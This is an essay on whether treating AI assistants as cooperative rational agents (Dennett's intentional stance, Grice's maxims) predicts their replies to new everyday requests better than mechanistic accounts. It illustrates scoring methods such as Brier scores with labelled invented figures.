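# Predicting how AI assistants answer new everyday requests: the intentional stance compared with mechanistic accounts

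## Three ways to predict an AI assistant, and the claim to be tested

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers requests written in ordinary language. Most people who use one know little about how it works, yet they have definite expectations of it. Someone who types "dinner for six on Friday, one guest is vegetarian and my oven is broken" expects a menu that includes a meatless dish and needs no oven, although they have never seen the assistant answer that request. They expect this because they treat the assistant as a cooperative interlocutor, a conversation partner who works out what a speaker wants and tries to supply it.

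Some people think such expectations are the best predictions available for everyday requests, because no one can yet predict an assistant's answers from a description of its internal workings. The terms for discussing this come from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), who distinguished three "stances" a person can take towards a thing to predict it. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) explains them with the example of a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move.

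### The chess computer

An opponent who knows the computer's program can follow its instructions to work out its next move. Dennett calls this the design stance. The forecaster predicts from what each part is for, and the prediction is correct as long as every part does its job. The parts can be large, such as a strategy generator and a consequence tester, or small, such as multipliers and dividers, or transistors and switches. Most everyday predictions about machinery are of this kind. For example, a typist can expect the bell to ring as the carriage nears the margin without knowing what the bell is made of.

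In the physical stance, the forecaster ignores purposes and uses the machine's actual state and the laws of nature to trace the effects of each input through the circuits until a reply is printed. A forecaster can predict a breakdown, such as the failure of a flooded computer, only from this stance. The method would also work in principle for a functioning chess computer, but Dennett thought the labour "pointless and herculean" because more physical variables matter than any calculator could handle.

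By 1971 the design stance no longer worked for predicting the best chess programs either, even for their own designers. An opponent's best hope was to play the machine much as one plays an intelligent person, by working out the most rational move given its goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), its constraints (the rules and the position) and the information it has, and then expecting that move. This is the intentional stance. Like the design stance, it assumes that the machine works as designed, but it also assumes that the design is good.

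Dennett called such predictions "very precarious". The opponent may misjudge the computer's goals or information, the position may have no single best move, or the opponent may play too weakly to find the best move. A flaw in the program can also make the prediction wrong, and the opponent cannot foresee this from the intentional stance. Dennett credited the programmers of the day for making the method work often enough to be useful. He also treated the choice of stance as a practical matter. The same person can consistently take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

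In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. A computer can fit this definition without having real beliefs. People do the same calculation and get the same forecast whether they speak of its "beliefs" or its "information-store".

### From beliefs and desires to a forecast

A decade later, Dennett (1981) set the method out as a procedure in *True Believers*. The forecaster decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs, and then what desires, it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose. The forecaster predicts that the agent will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. In many cases, though not all, a little practical reasoning from these beliefs and desires shows what the agent ought to do, and "that is what you predict the agent will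 do".

He adds rules for deciding what to attribute to the agent. The forecaster assumes that the agent believes all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has put within reach. The forecaster starts with the obvious desires, which for people include survival, food and comfort. A false belief or a bizarre desire needs a special explanation. The forecaster also starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, and revises this downward when the evidence demands.

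The person with the broken oven does all this without noticing. The assistant can "know" about the number of guests, the vegetarian and the oven because the message mentioned them. It can "know" about cooking because people have written so much about it. It "wants" to produce a usable menu because its makers built it to be useful. An agent with that knowledge and that aim would suggest dishes that can be cooked on the hob, at least one of them meatless, but this reasoning doesn't predict which dishes it would choose or how it would word the reply.

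Dennett accepts that limit. The method cannot be used to predict the exact words of a politician's speech, though it may be used to predict with great confidence that the politician will side with the unions. In chess, it seldom identifies a single move, but it can narrow a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

He illustrates what a forecaster gains in exchange by imagining a contest between a human and a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. Both overhear Mrs Gardner say on the telephone that someone is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and will buy wine on the way. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after working through every junction and near-collision along the route, and the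 human's success without those calculations would look like magic to anyone who lacked the intentional stance.

Dennett himself points out that the intentional stance can predict even the lectern in his lecture room. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, we can predict that it will stay put. The prediction is worthless because everybody already knew that the lectern would not move. Predictions about assistants can be worthless for the same reason. "The reply will be in English and on the subject of food" would almost certainly be true of the dinner request, but nobody needs to attribute beliefs and desires to the assistant to predict that. A record of successful predictions therefore means little until someone compares it with what a much simpler method would have achieved.

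### What a language model is

The core of an AI assistant is a language model. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes such models as mathematical models of how tokens follow one another in a vast body of human writing. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a likely continuation is "Neil Armstrong". The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts automatically, rather than on rules that programmers write about particular topics.

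A model like this does not yet answer questions, since a question in a text can be followed by many things other than an answer. Shanahan explains that the software around the model can get answers from it by placing the user's question at the end of a script-like text in which a clever and knowledgeable assistant has already answered a question or two. If the user then asks which country lies south of Rwanda, the assistant's most likely next line names Burundi.

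Instruction tuning builds that behaviour into the weights. To make the text-predicting model answer requests, developers train it further on examples of requests and good responses. They commonly also have people rate responses, then train the model to make the approved kinds more probable. Shanahan gives the example of an invented politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public reveres and half reviles. Before tuning, the model might be equally likely to continue "Boris Frump is a" with high praise or a crude insult. If the raters favoured neutral language, the tuned model continues with something like "well-known politician".

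On his account, the tuned model is still a model of which words come next, only "slightly skewed". But the skew matters a good deal to anyone trying to predict the model's replies. Without it, a reply is as likely to be abusive as flattering. Tuning produces a reply that anyone used to polite conversation could have guessed.

For an AI assistant, the nearest equivalent of the physical stance is to compute the output from the weights. But running the model does exactly that, so the result is the reply itself rather than a forecast of it, and nobody could do the calculation by hand. Dennett noted in an aside about chess computers that tracing the physics would also fail if somebody built a radium "randomizer" into the machine. Assistants usually do contain a randomiser, in software, because the program draws each token by chance according to the model's probabilities. The same request can therefore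 get different replies.

The design stance allows slightly more prediction. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, notes that developers have trained these systems to simulate human conversation, so a forecaster can expect a suitable reply. To show how limited this prediction is, he imagines a model trained on a language the forecaster does not know. The forecaster can still predict that its replies will be suitable, but not what they will be. Predicting a particular reply requires considering what the request means, and Frankish argues that a forecaster who does this has moved to the intentional stance.

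A mechanistic account would describe the components inside the trained model and how they produce its output. In one of Shanahan's examples, a prompt pairs "brink, brank" with "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" with "spluffy", then ends with "crick, crack". The most likely continuation is "cruck". Shanahan thinks it plausible that a large enough model acquires a fairly general mechanism for completing patterns. A mechanistic account would have to find that mechanism in the network, identify which components detect the shared pattern, and show how their activity raises the probability of "cruck" and how disabling them changes the output. In Dennett's scheme, this is closest to a design-stance description, except that nobody drew up the design in advance, so researchers have to work it out from the trained model. For the dinner request, the account would have to explain how the model combines information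 about the guests and the oven with a lot of knowledge about cooking.

### The argument in five steps

No single text is the standard source of the argument that the intentional stance wins this comparison. Different writers defend different parts of it. In full it runs:

1. The intentional stance yields forecasts for nearly all ordinary new requests, at almost no cost.
2. Those forecasts are mostly right.
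3. No mechanistic account yields forecasts of the responses to such requests.
4. So the intentional stance is the best predictor available in ordinary use.
5. So it is justified to say that the assistant understands requests.

A forecast here is a checkable statement about a model's response to a request, made before the model has run on that request. A request is new if the forecaster has not seen the model answer that combination of task, details and conditions.

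Frankish comes closest to defending the three premises together. He considers each stance in turn and concludes that for language models the intentional strategy looks like "the only practicable one". He argues from the size of the models and the vagueness of the design stance, but doesn't examine what researchers have found inside the models. The premise about mechanistic accounts therefore still needs evidence.

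Frankish supports the accuracy of the forecasts with an informal trial of ChatGPT 3.5, now an old system. He asked it where the novelist Balzac was married, where the bride was that day, and where Sally should go if she wants to visit the town where Balzac, her favourite author, was married. The replies all fit the belief that the wedding took place in Berdychiv in Ukraine, and Frankish doubts that anyone could have predicted them without ascribing that belief to the model. However, he does not report writing down any predictions beforehand, and in another trial the model put the wedding in Paris. A forecast that the reply would name a town would still have been right in that trial, but a forecast that the reply would be correct would have failed. Whether intentional forecasts are "mostly right" therefore depends heavily on whether they predict the kind of answer the model will give or that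 the answer will be correct.

The idea behind step 4 comes from *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024). Lederman and Mahowald write that descriptions in terms of belief and desire carry less information than a complete physical description but are "more efficient for making high-level predictions". They say this first about people, then argue that something similar holds for language models. Their example is a model that makes up a new name for a historical figure and keeps using it, which is quite different from an everyday task like planning a dinner.

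Even if all three premises are true, it does not quite follow that the intentional stance is the best predictor. It could predict better than every mechanistic account and still do worse than another method, such as consulting a record of how the assistant has handled similar requests or asking a second language model to guess the assistant's reply. Dennett allowed for the use of such a record. He observed that when a person is too erratic for the intentional stance, enough evidence about that person's patterns of response can support "a species of design stance" instead.

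Dennett did not regard the intentional stance as a substitute for mechanism, either. A theory that explains behaviour by beliefs assumes intelligence it has not yet explained, which Dennett calls taking out a loan of intelligence. The theorist must eventually show how unintelligent parts produce the behaviour. Someone can therefore think the intentional stance is the best way to predict an assistant and still think it explains nothing about how the assistant works.

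A reader may accept step 4 and reject step 5, because step 4 compares methods of prediction, while step 5 is about whether the assistant itself understands. Getting from step 4 to step 5 takes an extra premise, that being predictable in this way amounts to understanding or at least is good evidence of it. In 1981 Dennett held a similar view about belief: any system that the intentional strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". His 1971 paper gives step 5 less support, because there Dennett says that the success of an intentional prediction neither confirms nor disconfirms any particular picture of a system's design. If understanding requires a certain kind of inner organisation, good forecasts alone cannot show that the assistant understands.

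Not all writers who find the intentional stance useful for language models accept the stronger conclusion. Frankish, who adopts Dennett's generous view of belief, credits the models with millions of beliefs but denies that they are communicative partners. Lederman and Mahowald are open to the idea that the models lack semantic understanding. Shanahan urges the most caution. He does not object when people say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, because nobody takes the phrase literally, but he worries that language models sound human enough to blur the line between figurative and literal use. He argues that a simple question-answering system does not know that a person is asking or what that person wants to know. His objection concerns what people may conclude about the assistant and leaves open how often they predict its replies correctly.

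## What counts as a forecast, and how to measure its cost, coverage and accuracy

To measure how often people predict an assistant's replies correctly, we have to decide which of their expectations count as forecasts and what a good score would be, because almost anyone would look like an expert under a loose enough standard.

### Forecasts and new requests

A forecast is a claim about the model's reply that the forecaster makes before running the model and that readers can check afterward. Readers can check "At least one dish will contain no meat" by reading the ingredients, but they may never agree on whether "The reply will be good" came true.

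"It will contain the word 'the'" also counts as a forecast, but it will be true of almost every English reply longer than a line, so it is no more informative than predicting that Dennett's lectern will stay put. "It will be polite" is nearly as safe, and it is vague until someone decides what counts as rude. Neither forecast improves on the guess of someone who knows how assistants usually reply but has not seen the request. Predicting a polite reply is a real test if a user asks for a savage roast of their own haircut, because the reply might well be rude.

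A content forecast is about what the reply will address, its form, and which of the user's stated or implied conditions it will meet. A correctness forecast is about whether the reply will be right. For the dinner request, "no recipe will use the oven" is a content forecast and "the cooking times will work" is a correctness forecast. A reader can usually check a content forecast from the request and reply alone, but needs an answer key, a test or an expert to check a correctness forecast.

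Some cases are less clear. If an assistant labels a stew vegetarian but includes Worcestershire sauce, which usually contains anchovies, the forecast "the reply will offer a dish labelled vegetarian" would be true, but "the vegetarian guest can eat it" would be false. A forecast that the assistant will give 408 as the product of 17 and 24 names specific content, but it comes true only if the answer is right, so it belongs with the correctness forecasts.

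Whether a request is new depends on what the forecaster has seen the model answer, not on the model's training text, which may have included thousands of similar requests. *LLMBridge* (2024), a paper on cutting the cost of using language models, gives the example of "Tell me about Philadelphia" and "Talk to me about the city of Philadelphia". If a forecaster has seen the reply to one, the other is not new. By contrast, "Why is X good?" and "Why is X bad?", an example from *TweakLLM* (2025), share nearly all their words but need different answers.

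Earlier messages matter too. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who types "10 more" after asking for three cultural activities to do with teenagers. Many people have typed those two words, but the right reply depends on what came before them.

A fair test of the intentional stance needs requests that differ from past ones in ways that change the answer. A request that only changes the dinner from six guests to seven is new, but a forecaster can copy almost all of the earlier reply.

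### What people ask, and how often they repeat it

The argument is about ordinary use, so a test should draw on the requests people ordinarily make. Chatterji and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, used language models to classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. By the end of that period, practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, made up about 29% of messages, while writing and information-seeking each made up about 24%. Only 4.2% of messages over the whole period concerned computer programming. In June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier.

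The team also sorted messages by what the user wanted. About 49% asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, and 11% did neither, such as messages expressing a feeling.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion users, and the three most common topics were unchanged. Requests involving images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages. People were more than twice as likely to ask for a finished product at work as outside it. These figures come from the company that sells the assistant, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges that they probably underrepresent business and technical use because they exclude company accounts and Codex, its coding tool.

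This mix of requests makes content forecasts especially useful. An edited email or a workout plan has no single right answer, and the user mostly wants to know whether the reply will do what they asked. About two-thirds of writing messages ask ChatGPT to change text the user supplies, and that text will usually be new to the forecaster. Correctness matters more for the quarter of messages that seek information.

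How often requests repeat is harder to establish. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 comparisons of two models' replies by visitors to Arena's website from May to December 2024. About 75% of each day's requests differed significantly from every request on earlier days, and the repeats were largely greetings. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024), an earlier analysis of data from the same site, found that about 9% of one set of requests had the same or nearly the same wording as others.

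*TweakLLM* reports much more repetition. The researchers took two large collections of chatbot conversations, stored half of the requests from each, and compared the other half with the stored ones. In one collection, 68% of the new requests closely resembled a stored one, compared with 40% in the other. These figures depend on how the software measures resemblance, where the researchers set the cut-off, and how many requests are stored. Close matches can also be different requests. When the researchers tried similar software on pairs of Quora questions, about 10% of its matches at a fairly loose cut-off were pairs that human judges had marked as different.

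A forecaster's own past requests are the most relevant history. *MeanCache* (2024) examined 27,000 queries from 20 regular ChatGPT users and found that 31% of a user's queries resembled an earlier one by the same person. The sample is small and habits may have changed since, but the result suggests that most requests are new to the person typing them. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users had also tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up as in their first month.

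### Trading accuracy for effort

Nobody can predict every detail of the reply to a new request, and few people need to. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses six pictures to explain what a forecaster can ignore. Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots. A program prints alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots along each row, starting with black, which makes five black bars. It then adds random noise. The bars are obvious in the cleanest picture, which has a noise ratio of 1%. Others have 10%, 25% or 33% noise, and the one with 50% looks like random dots.

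Suppose someone wants to send one of these pictures to a friend. They could send any picture by giving the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). For the cleanest picture, describing the bars and then listing the few dots that break the pattern is much shorter. By Dennett's test, a pattern in some data is real if the data has a description shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has found that description.

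Knowing about the bars saves fewer bits as the noise grows. If the noise ratio is the chance that a dot has the wrong colour, information theory gives the minimum average number of bits needed to record the exceptions: about 73 at 1% noise, 422 at 10%, 730 at 25% and 823 at 33%. At 50% it takes the full 900, so knowing about the bars no longer helps.

The sender can shorten the message further by leaving out detail. They can report every exception, or just "bars with 25% noise", or simply "bars". People who predict an assistant's reply usually treat its exact wording as noise. They might expect a menu for six that needs no oven, without caring which synonyms the assistant uses.

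Dennett then imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern, such as the bars in the picture with 33% noise, and chooses his odds to allow for many misses. Brown has found a further pattern in what Jones takes for noise, and misses only about 5% of the time. But Brown needs much more work to calculate each prediction, so Jones can place more bets and may end up just as rich. Which pattern is better depends on how quickly each person can spot theirs, how dangerous mistakes are and how much effort they can spare.

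Dennett applied the same reasoning to neuroscience. The philosopher Paul Churchland expected brain science to discover a pattern so superior to talk of beliefs that people would stop talking that way, except perhaps in daily life. Dennett replied that a more exact pattern might be too cumbersome for people to want to use. Similarly, a mechanistic account of an AI assistant could predict better than the intentional stance but take too much work for everyday use.

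The intentional stance also relies on prior knowledge that is easy to overlook. "What a sensible cook would suggest" is a short description only for people who already know a lot about cooking. Dennett notes that expert chess players take in a position from a real game at a glance but do much worse when someone places the same pieces at random. A full measure of a forecast's cost would therefore include what the forecaster had to learn beforehand, even if they learned it for other reasons.

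### Agents and devices

Dennett's test can show that a pattern exists, but it does not measure whether the intentional stance predicts a particular system better than a mechanical description does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, offer a way to compare the two. They describe a "device" by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. They then ask which kind of description gave the observed behaviour the higher probability:

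P(agent | x, y) = G(y | x) / [G(y | x) + D(y | x)]

Here x is the series of inputs to the system and y is the series of its outputs. D(y | x) is the probability of those outputs under the device descriptions, averaged over all possible rules, with each rule weighted by how plausible the observer found it beforehand. G(y | x) is the same kind of average over agents, one for each possible goal. An agent usually takes one of the best available actions for its goal, but sometimes takes another. P(agent | x, y) is the probability the observer should then give to the system being an agent. Orseau and colleagues initially give agents and devices a probability of one half each, so the halves cancel out of the formula.

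They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions had four possible goals, one per balloon. The device descriptions were rules for reacting to the square in front and the triangle's last move. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions gave its moves a probability roughly 940 times as high as the device descriptions did. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the device descriptions gave its moves a much higher probability. A rule for turning when it meets a wall is enough to predict the wall-following triangle, even though an onlooker might say it "wants to avoid walls".

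In another run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device descriptions predicted this better than describing the triangle as an agent with a fixed goal, but describing it as an agent that could change goals predicted it best. A forecaster who takes the intentional stance can likewise fail by attributing the wrong goal when a better choice would have predicted the behaviour.

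One method can predict better than another and still do worse than a blind guess. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the formula gave a 92% probability that it was a device. On Orseau and colleagues' scale, where lower is better, the device descriptions scored 141.6 and the agent descriptions 144.1. Giving each of the four possible moves a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.6.

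This formula can't be applied directly to an assistant's replies, because it would need a list of possible goals and a list of possible rules for producing text. Orseau and colleagues also left out the design stance. They do discuss the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network resembles a language model in an important respect, because it can play at a high level without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line. So a system that merely reacts to its input can still be much easier to describe as an agent.

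### Scoring two methods

One method can have better coverage while another has better accuracy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a researcher draws 100 requests at random from ordinary use and tries to predict whether each reply will contain a numbered list. A broad method, which treats the assistant as a cooperative partner, makes forecasts for 95 requests and gets 90% of those right. A narrow method, which traces the model's internal components, makes forecasts for 2 requests and gets both right.

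The broad method produces 85.5 right forecasts and 9.5 wrong ones on average, while the narrow method produces 2 right and none wrong. For someone deciding how to phrase a request while cooking, the broad method is clearly more useful. A company that sends replies straight into software that crashes on numbered lists may prefer the narrow method and use only the 2 replies it is sure about. If a wrong forecast does c times as much harm as a right one does good, the broad method has a net value of 85.5 − 9.5c and the narrow method has a net value of 2, so the broad method is better until c reaches about 8.8.

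Some mistakes matter more than others. Dennett imagines two people who interpret a woman called Ella about equally well over the long run but disagree about whether she will kill herself. Their average scores would hide their disagreement on the forecast that mattered most. The narrow method's perfect record of two out of two is also weak evidence, because coin flips would match it a quarter of the time. These numbers leave out the time each forecast takes. If the narrow method took a specialist a week per request, few people would use it even for the requests it covers.

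Counting right and wrong forecasts also ignores how confident the forecaster was. The Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, takes this into account by averaging the squared errors of probability forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of forecasts. For each one, p is the probability the forecaster gave to the event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Σ means adding up the results for all forecasts. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

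Suppose 60% of replies contain a numbered list. A person who knows only this base rate says 60% every time. Their squared error is 0.4² = 0.16 when a list appears and 0.6² = 0.36 when it does not, so the average is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Someone using the broad method says 90% when they expect a list and 10% when they do not. Their squared error is 0.01 when they are right and 0.81 when they are wrong. If they are right 90% of the time, the average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Someone using the narrow method says 100% or 0% and is right in both cases, so their average squared error is 0.

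To compare the methods on all 100 requests, the researcher can fill the gaps in each method's coverage with the base-rate guess:

| Method (invented figures) | Requests covered | Brier score on those | Brier score on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 95 | 0.09 | 0.098 |
| Narrow | 2 | 0 | 0.235 |
| Base-rate guess | 100 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The narrow method is best on the requests it covers, but over the whole set it barely improves on the base-rate guess.

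The broad method's advantage also depends on the question. If the researcher asks whether each reply will be polite, and 98% of replies are, the base-rate guess scores about 0.02. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time and gives 90% confidence scores 0.09, which is worse than the base-rate guess. So "mostly right", the standard in the argument's second premise, is too weak unless the forecasts also beat the base rate.

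Even a perfect forecaster cannot always score 0, because assistants' replies are partly random. If the same request produces a numbered list half the time, the best forecast is 50%, and it scores 0.25 whether or not the reply contains one. Researchers can allow for this by running each request many times and comparing the forecast with the share of replies that contain a list.

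## How a forecast is drawn from a request

A Brier score measures how good a forecast was but doesn't show how the forecaster arrived at it. We can see how people arrive at a forecast by using this request to an AI assistant as an example: "My flatmate is vegetarian and hates coriander. We have one pan and forty minutes. Tell me what to cook, no list of options."

Most people would expect the assistant to name one dish without meat or coriander that can be made in one pan within forty minutes, and to explain how to make it. The user explicitly asks for very little of this. The message contains one instruction (tell me what to cook), one restriction on the reply (no list of options), and some facts about a flatmate and a kitchen. The user never says that the flatmate will be eating, and never asks for a recipe.

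### Reading facts as conditions

A forecaster can fill these gaps with Dennett's procedure, as with the broken oven, by treating the assistant as a rational agent that wants to help. Such an agent would ask why someone who wants dinner would mention each of these facts.

The user mentioned the flatmate's diet, which only matters if the flatmate is going to eat, so the dish will contain no meat or fish. The same reasoning almost certainly rules out coriander leaves. The forecaster should be less sure about the ground seeds, which are in most curry powders, because some people who hate the leaves don't mind the seeds. Someone with six pans would have no reason to say "We have one pan", though it would be literally true, so the recipe can't tell the user to boil rice in a second one. Forty minutes presumably has to cover the chopping as well as the cooking. The single word "shakshuka" would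 answer "tell me what to cook", but a person in a hurry also needs ingredients, quantities and steps.

Other expectations are weaker. "We" suggests two portions, but there may be a third person at the table. The dish is hard to predict, since a chickpea stew, a frittata and fried noodles would all fit. The wording, the length and whether the assistant adds a sympathetic remark about coriander are also hard to predict. The forecaster should decide beforehand what will count as a miss, because if the recipe calls for "spinach or kale", a strict judge might call that a list of options.

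### Grice's maxims

People make inferences like these whenever they talk to each other. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, set out the assumptions behind them. Paul Grice, a British philosopher of language, observed that a conversation is usually a joint effort with a purpose that both sides recognise. His cooperative principle is that each person should contribute whatever that purpose requires at that point in the conversation. He added more specific rules, which he called maxims, under four headings:

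- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** don't say what you believe is false or what you lack evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Grice thought people expect the same things of each other when they work together without talking as they do in conversation. A person mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. A cook who needs sugar doesn't expect salt. While mixing the ingredients, the cook doesn't expect to be handed a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth might be welcome later. People also expect a helper to make clear what they are doing and to do it promptly.

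A forecaster can use the maxims both to interpret the user's message and to predict the reply. In Grice's account, a hearer works out what a speaker implies by assuming that the speaker is cooperating and asking what the speaker must be thinking for the remark to make sense as a contribution. In the dinner request, the user said that the flatmate is vegetarian, which would be irrelevant to a question about what to cook unless the flatmate were going to eat the meal. The user can expect any reader to see this, so the user has implied that the dish should be meatless. This inference depends on the maxim of Relation. The inference from "one pan" to "only one pan" depends on Quantity, because someone with three pans who mentioned only one would be giving less information than a cook needs. Both inferences also need background knowledge, such as what vegetarians eat and that rice is usually cooked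 in its own pan.

Quantity supports the forecast that the reply will include ingredients and steps but not the history of the dish, and Manner supports the forecast that the steps will come in the order the cook needs them. Relation supports the forecast that the reply will suggest a dinner rather than give advice on getting along with a fussy flatmate. Quality supports a forecast about correctness, that the dish will cook in the time given.

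Sometimes two of Grice's maxims conflict. In one of his examples, two people are planning a trip through France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." That is less than the questioner needs, but the speaker doesn't know the town, and naming one would mean saying something without evidence. An assistant that has no information about how hot the user's hob gets is in a similar position. The forecaster can therefore expect "eight to ten minutes" or "until soft" rather than an exact time.

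Grice admitted that he had written the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, and that they would need widening to cover talk that directs what others do. The dinner request is an example of such talk. He was also unsure why people can count on each other to follow the maxims. One answer, which he called dull but adequate, is that people learn to do so in childhood and keep the habit. He hoped to show that following the maxims is also rational for anyone who wants to communicate, but doubted that he could. An assistant has no childhood habits, so any reason to expect it to cooperate has to come from its training.

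Frankish treats the maxims as the rules of a "chat game" that assistants play, in which the player receives text and has to produce replies that people would consider cooperative. He attributes a single basic desire to the assistant, to play this game. Users can change the rules for a session. If they ask for a story, the reply no longer has to be true, and if they ask for verse, the usual standards of Manner change. The instruction "No list of options" is a small rule change.

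### A literal reader and a keyword matcher

We can see what the assumption of understanding contributes to the forecast by dropping it. Suppose a forecaster thinks the assistant is a strictly literal reader that knows what each sentence means but doesn't consider why the user wrote it. This forecaster expects a reply that only names one dish. The dish could be roast chicken, because the user never said that the meal must suit the flatmate.

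Another forecaster thinks the assistant is a keyword matcher, which picks out the prominent words in a message and returns text that contains them. This forecaster would expect vegetarian one-pan recipes that take forty minutes and feature coriander, because the message contains "vegetarian", "coriander", "one pan" and "forty minutes". There would probably be several recipes, since the message also contains "list" and "options".

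| Part of the forecast | In the message | Cooperative partner | Literal reader | Keyword matcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dish, not a list | Stated | Yes | Yes | No |
| No meat or fish | Implied | Yes | No forecast | Yes |
| No coriander | Implied | Yes | No forecast | No |
| One pan only | Implied | Yes | No forecast | Yes |
| Within forty minutes | Implied | Yes | No forecast | Yes |
| Usable instructions | Implied | Yes | No | Yes |

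If the assistant gives the reply most people expect, the keyword forecast gets four of the six parts right with very little thought. It fails only on the two parts where the user mentions something in order to exclude it. If the user had asked for "a vegetarian one-pan dinner in forty minutes", the keyword forecast would have been as good as the cooperative one. A test can therefore show a benefit from assuming that the assistant understands only if it includes requests where the words and the user's purpose suggest different replies.

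### Indirect and ambiguous requests

In another of Grice's examples, a driver beside a stranded car tells a passer-by, "I am out of petrol," and the passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The driver hasn't asked for anything, but the passer-by takes the remark as a request for help. The driver can infer that the passer-by thinks the garage may be open and have petrol to sell, because otherwise the garage would not be worth mentioning.

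If the driver types the same words to an assistant, the forecast is weaker. The assistant may not have the car's location. It could explain how to stay safe at the roadside, suggest calling a breakdown service, ask where the driver is, or describe how to restart an engine that has run dry. The forecaster can be confident that the reply will offer practical help and won't define petrol, but can't say which kind of help it will be. Grice noticed that what speakers imply can be similarly indefinite. When several explanations would make a remark cooperative, the speaker has implied only that one or another of them is true, and the list of explanations may be open-ended.

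Ambiguous wording weakens a forecast by making several replies plausible. Suppose a user pastes in a cake recipe and writes, "Can you make this lighter?" A cooperative partner would change the recipe rather than take the question literally and answer "yes", but "lighter" could mean fewer calories or a fluffier texture. The assistant might choose the likelier meaning, offer both versions or ask which one the user wants. The forecast should therefore be a set of probabilities, such as (using invented figures) 60% for fewer calories, 20% for a fluffier cake and 20% for a question or a reply that covers both. Predicting only that the reply will be about the cake is much safer, but a keyword matcher would support the same forecast. Earlier messages can help. If the user has just complained that their last cake was too dense, a fluffier cake becomes the most likely meaning.

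### Do people need beliefs and desires to make these forecasts?

So far the forecaster has worked out what the assistant believes and wants, but people may predict behaviour in a simpler way. Andrews (2012) argues in *Do Apes Read Minds?* that people predict each other's everyday behaviour by many methods, most of which don't require thinking about beliefs and desires.

Andrews uses Dennett's own example against him. Anyone who overhears Mrs Gardner's telephone call can predict that her husband will bring wine, and needs only the rule that people generally do what they say they will do. Andrews thinks the prediction would be no more accurate if the forecaster also attributed to the husband a belief that he should keep his promise and a desire to keep it.

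She also argues that knowing someone's beliefs and desires is often not enough to predict what they will do. In one of her examples, Curt is choosing between fifteen flavours of ice cream. He rules out five and likes the other ten, so his beliefs and desires don't determine which of the ten he will order. If he orders pistachio 80% of the time, his past behaviour gives a much better forecast. The dinner forecast also leaves the choice of dish open.

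If Andrews is right, people might reach the dinner forecast in several other ways. They might apply a script, a familiar sequence of events in which each person has a role. Andrews gives the example of a customer withdrawing $100 at a bank. The customer predicts that the teller will hand over the money, just as they would predict that a cash machine will, because that is what tellers are for and they have always done it before. Similarly, people who have asked an assistant for recipes expect a title, a list of ingredients and numbered steps. This is a design-stance prediction, so a correct forecast of this kind is not evidence for the intentional stance.

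A script is less helpful for predicting details. From "Asked for dinner, the assistant gives a recipe", a forecaster can't tell that the recipe will call for cooking the rice in the same pan as everything else. To predict that, the forecaster could use a broader rule, such as "the assistant does what the user wants". This rule doesn't mention the assistant's beliefs or desires, but the forecaster has to work out what the user wants. Users forecasting the answers to their own requests already know this. Much of what looks like reading the assistant's mind may therefore be people knowing what they want and expecting the assistant to provide it.

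Forecasters might also imagine how they would answer the request themselves. According to simulation theory, this is how people predict one another. In the version that Andrews discusses most, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, the forecaster still starts by working out the other person's beliefs and desires, then pretends to have them and makes a decision without acting on it. That decision is the prediction. Andrews distinguishes this from a cruder method in which people ask what they would do without adjusting for differences between themselves and the other person.

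The cruder method works fairly well when the other person is similar to the forecaster, but it can mislead. Lee Ross and colleagues asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a board that read "Repent!" Those who agreed thought more than half of other students would too, while those who refused thought fewer than a quarter would agree. Similarly, someone who would cook a curry may be too confident that the assistant will suggest one.

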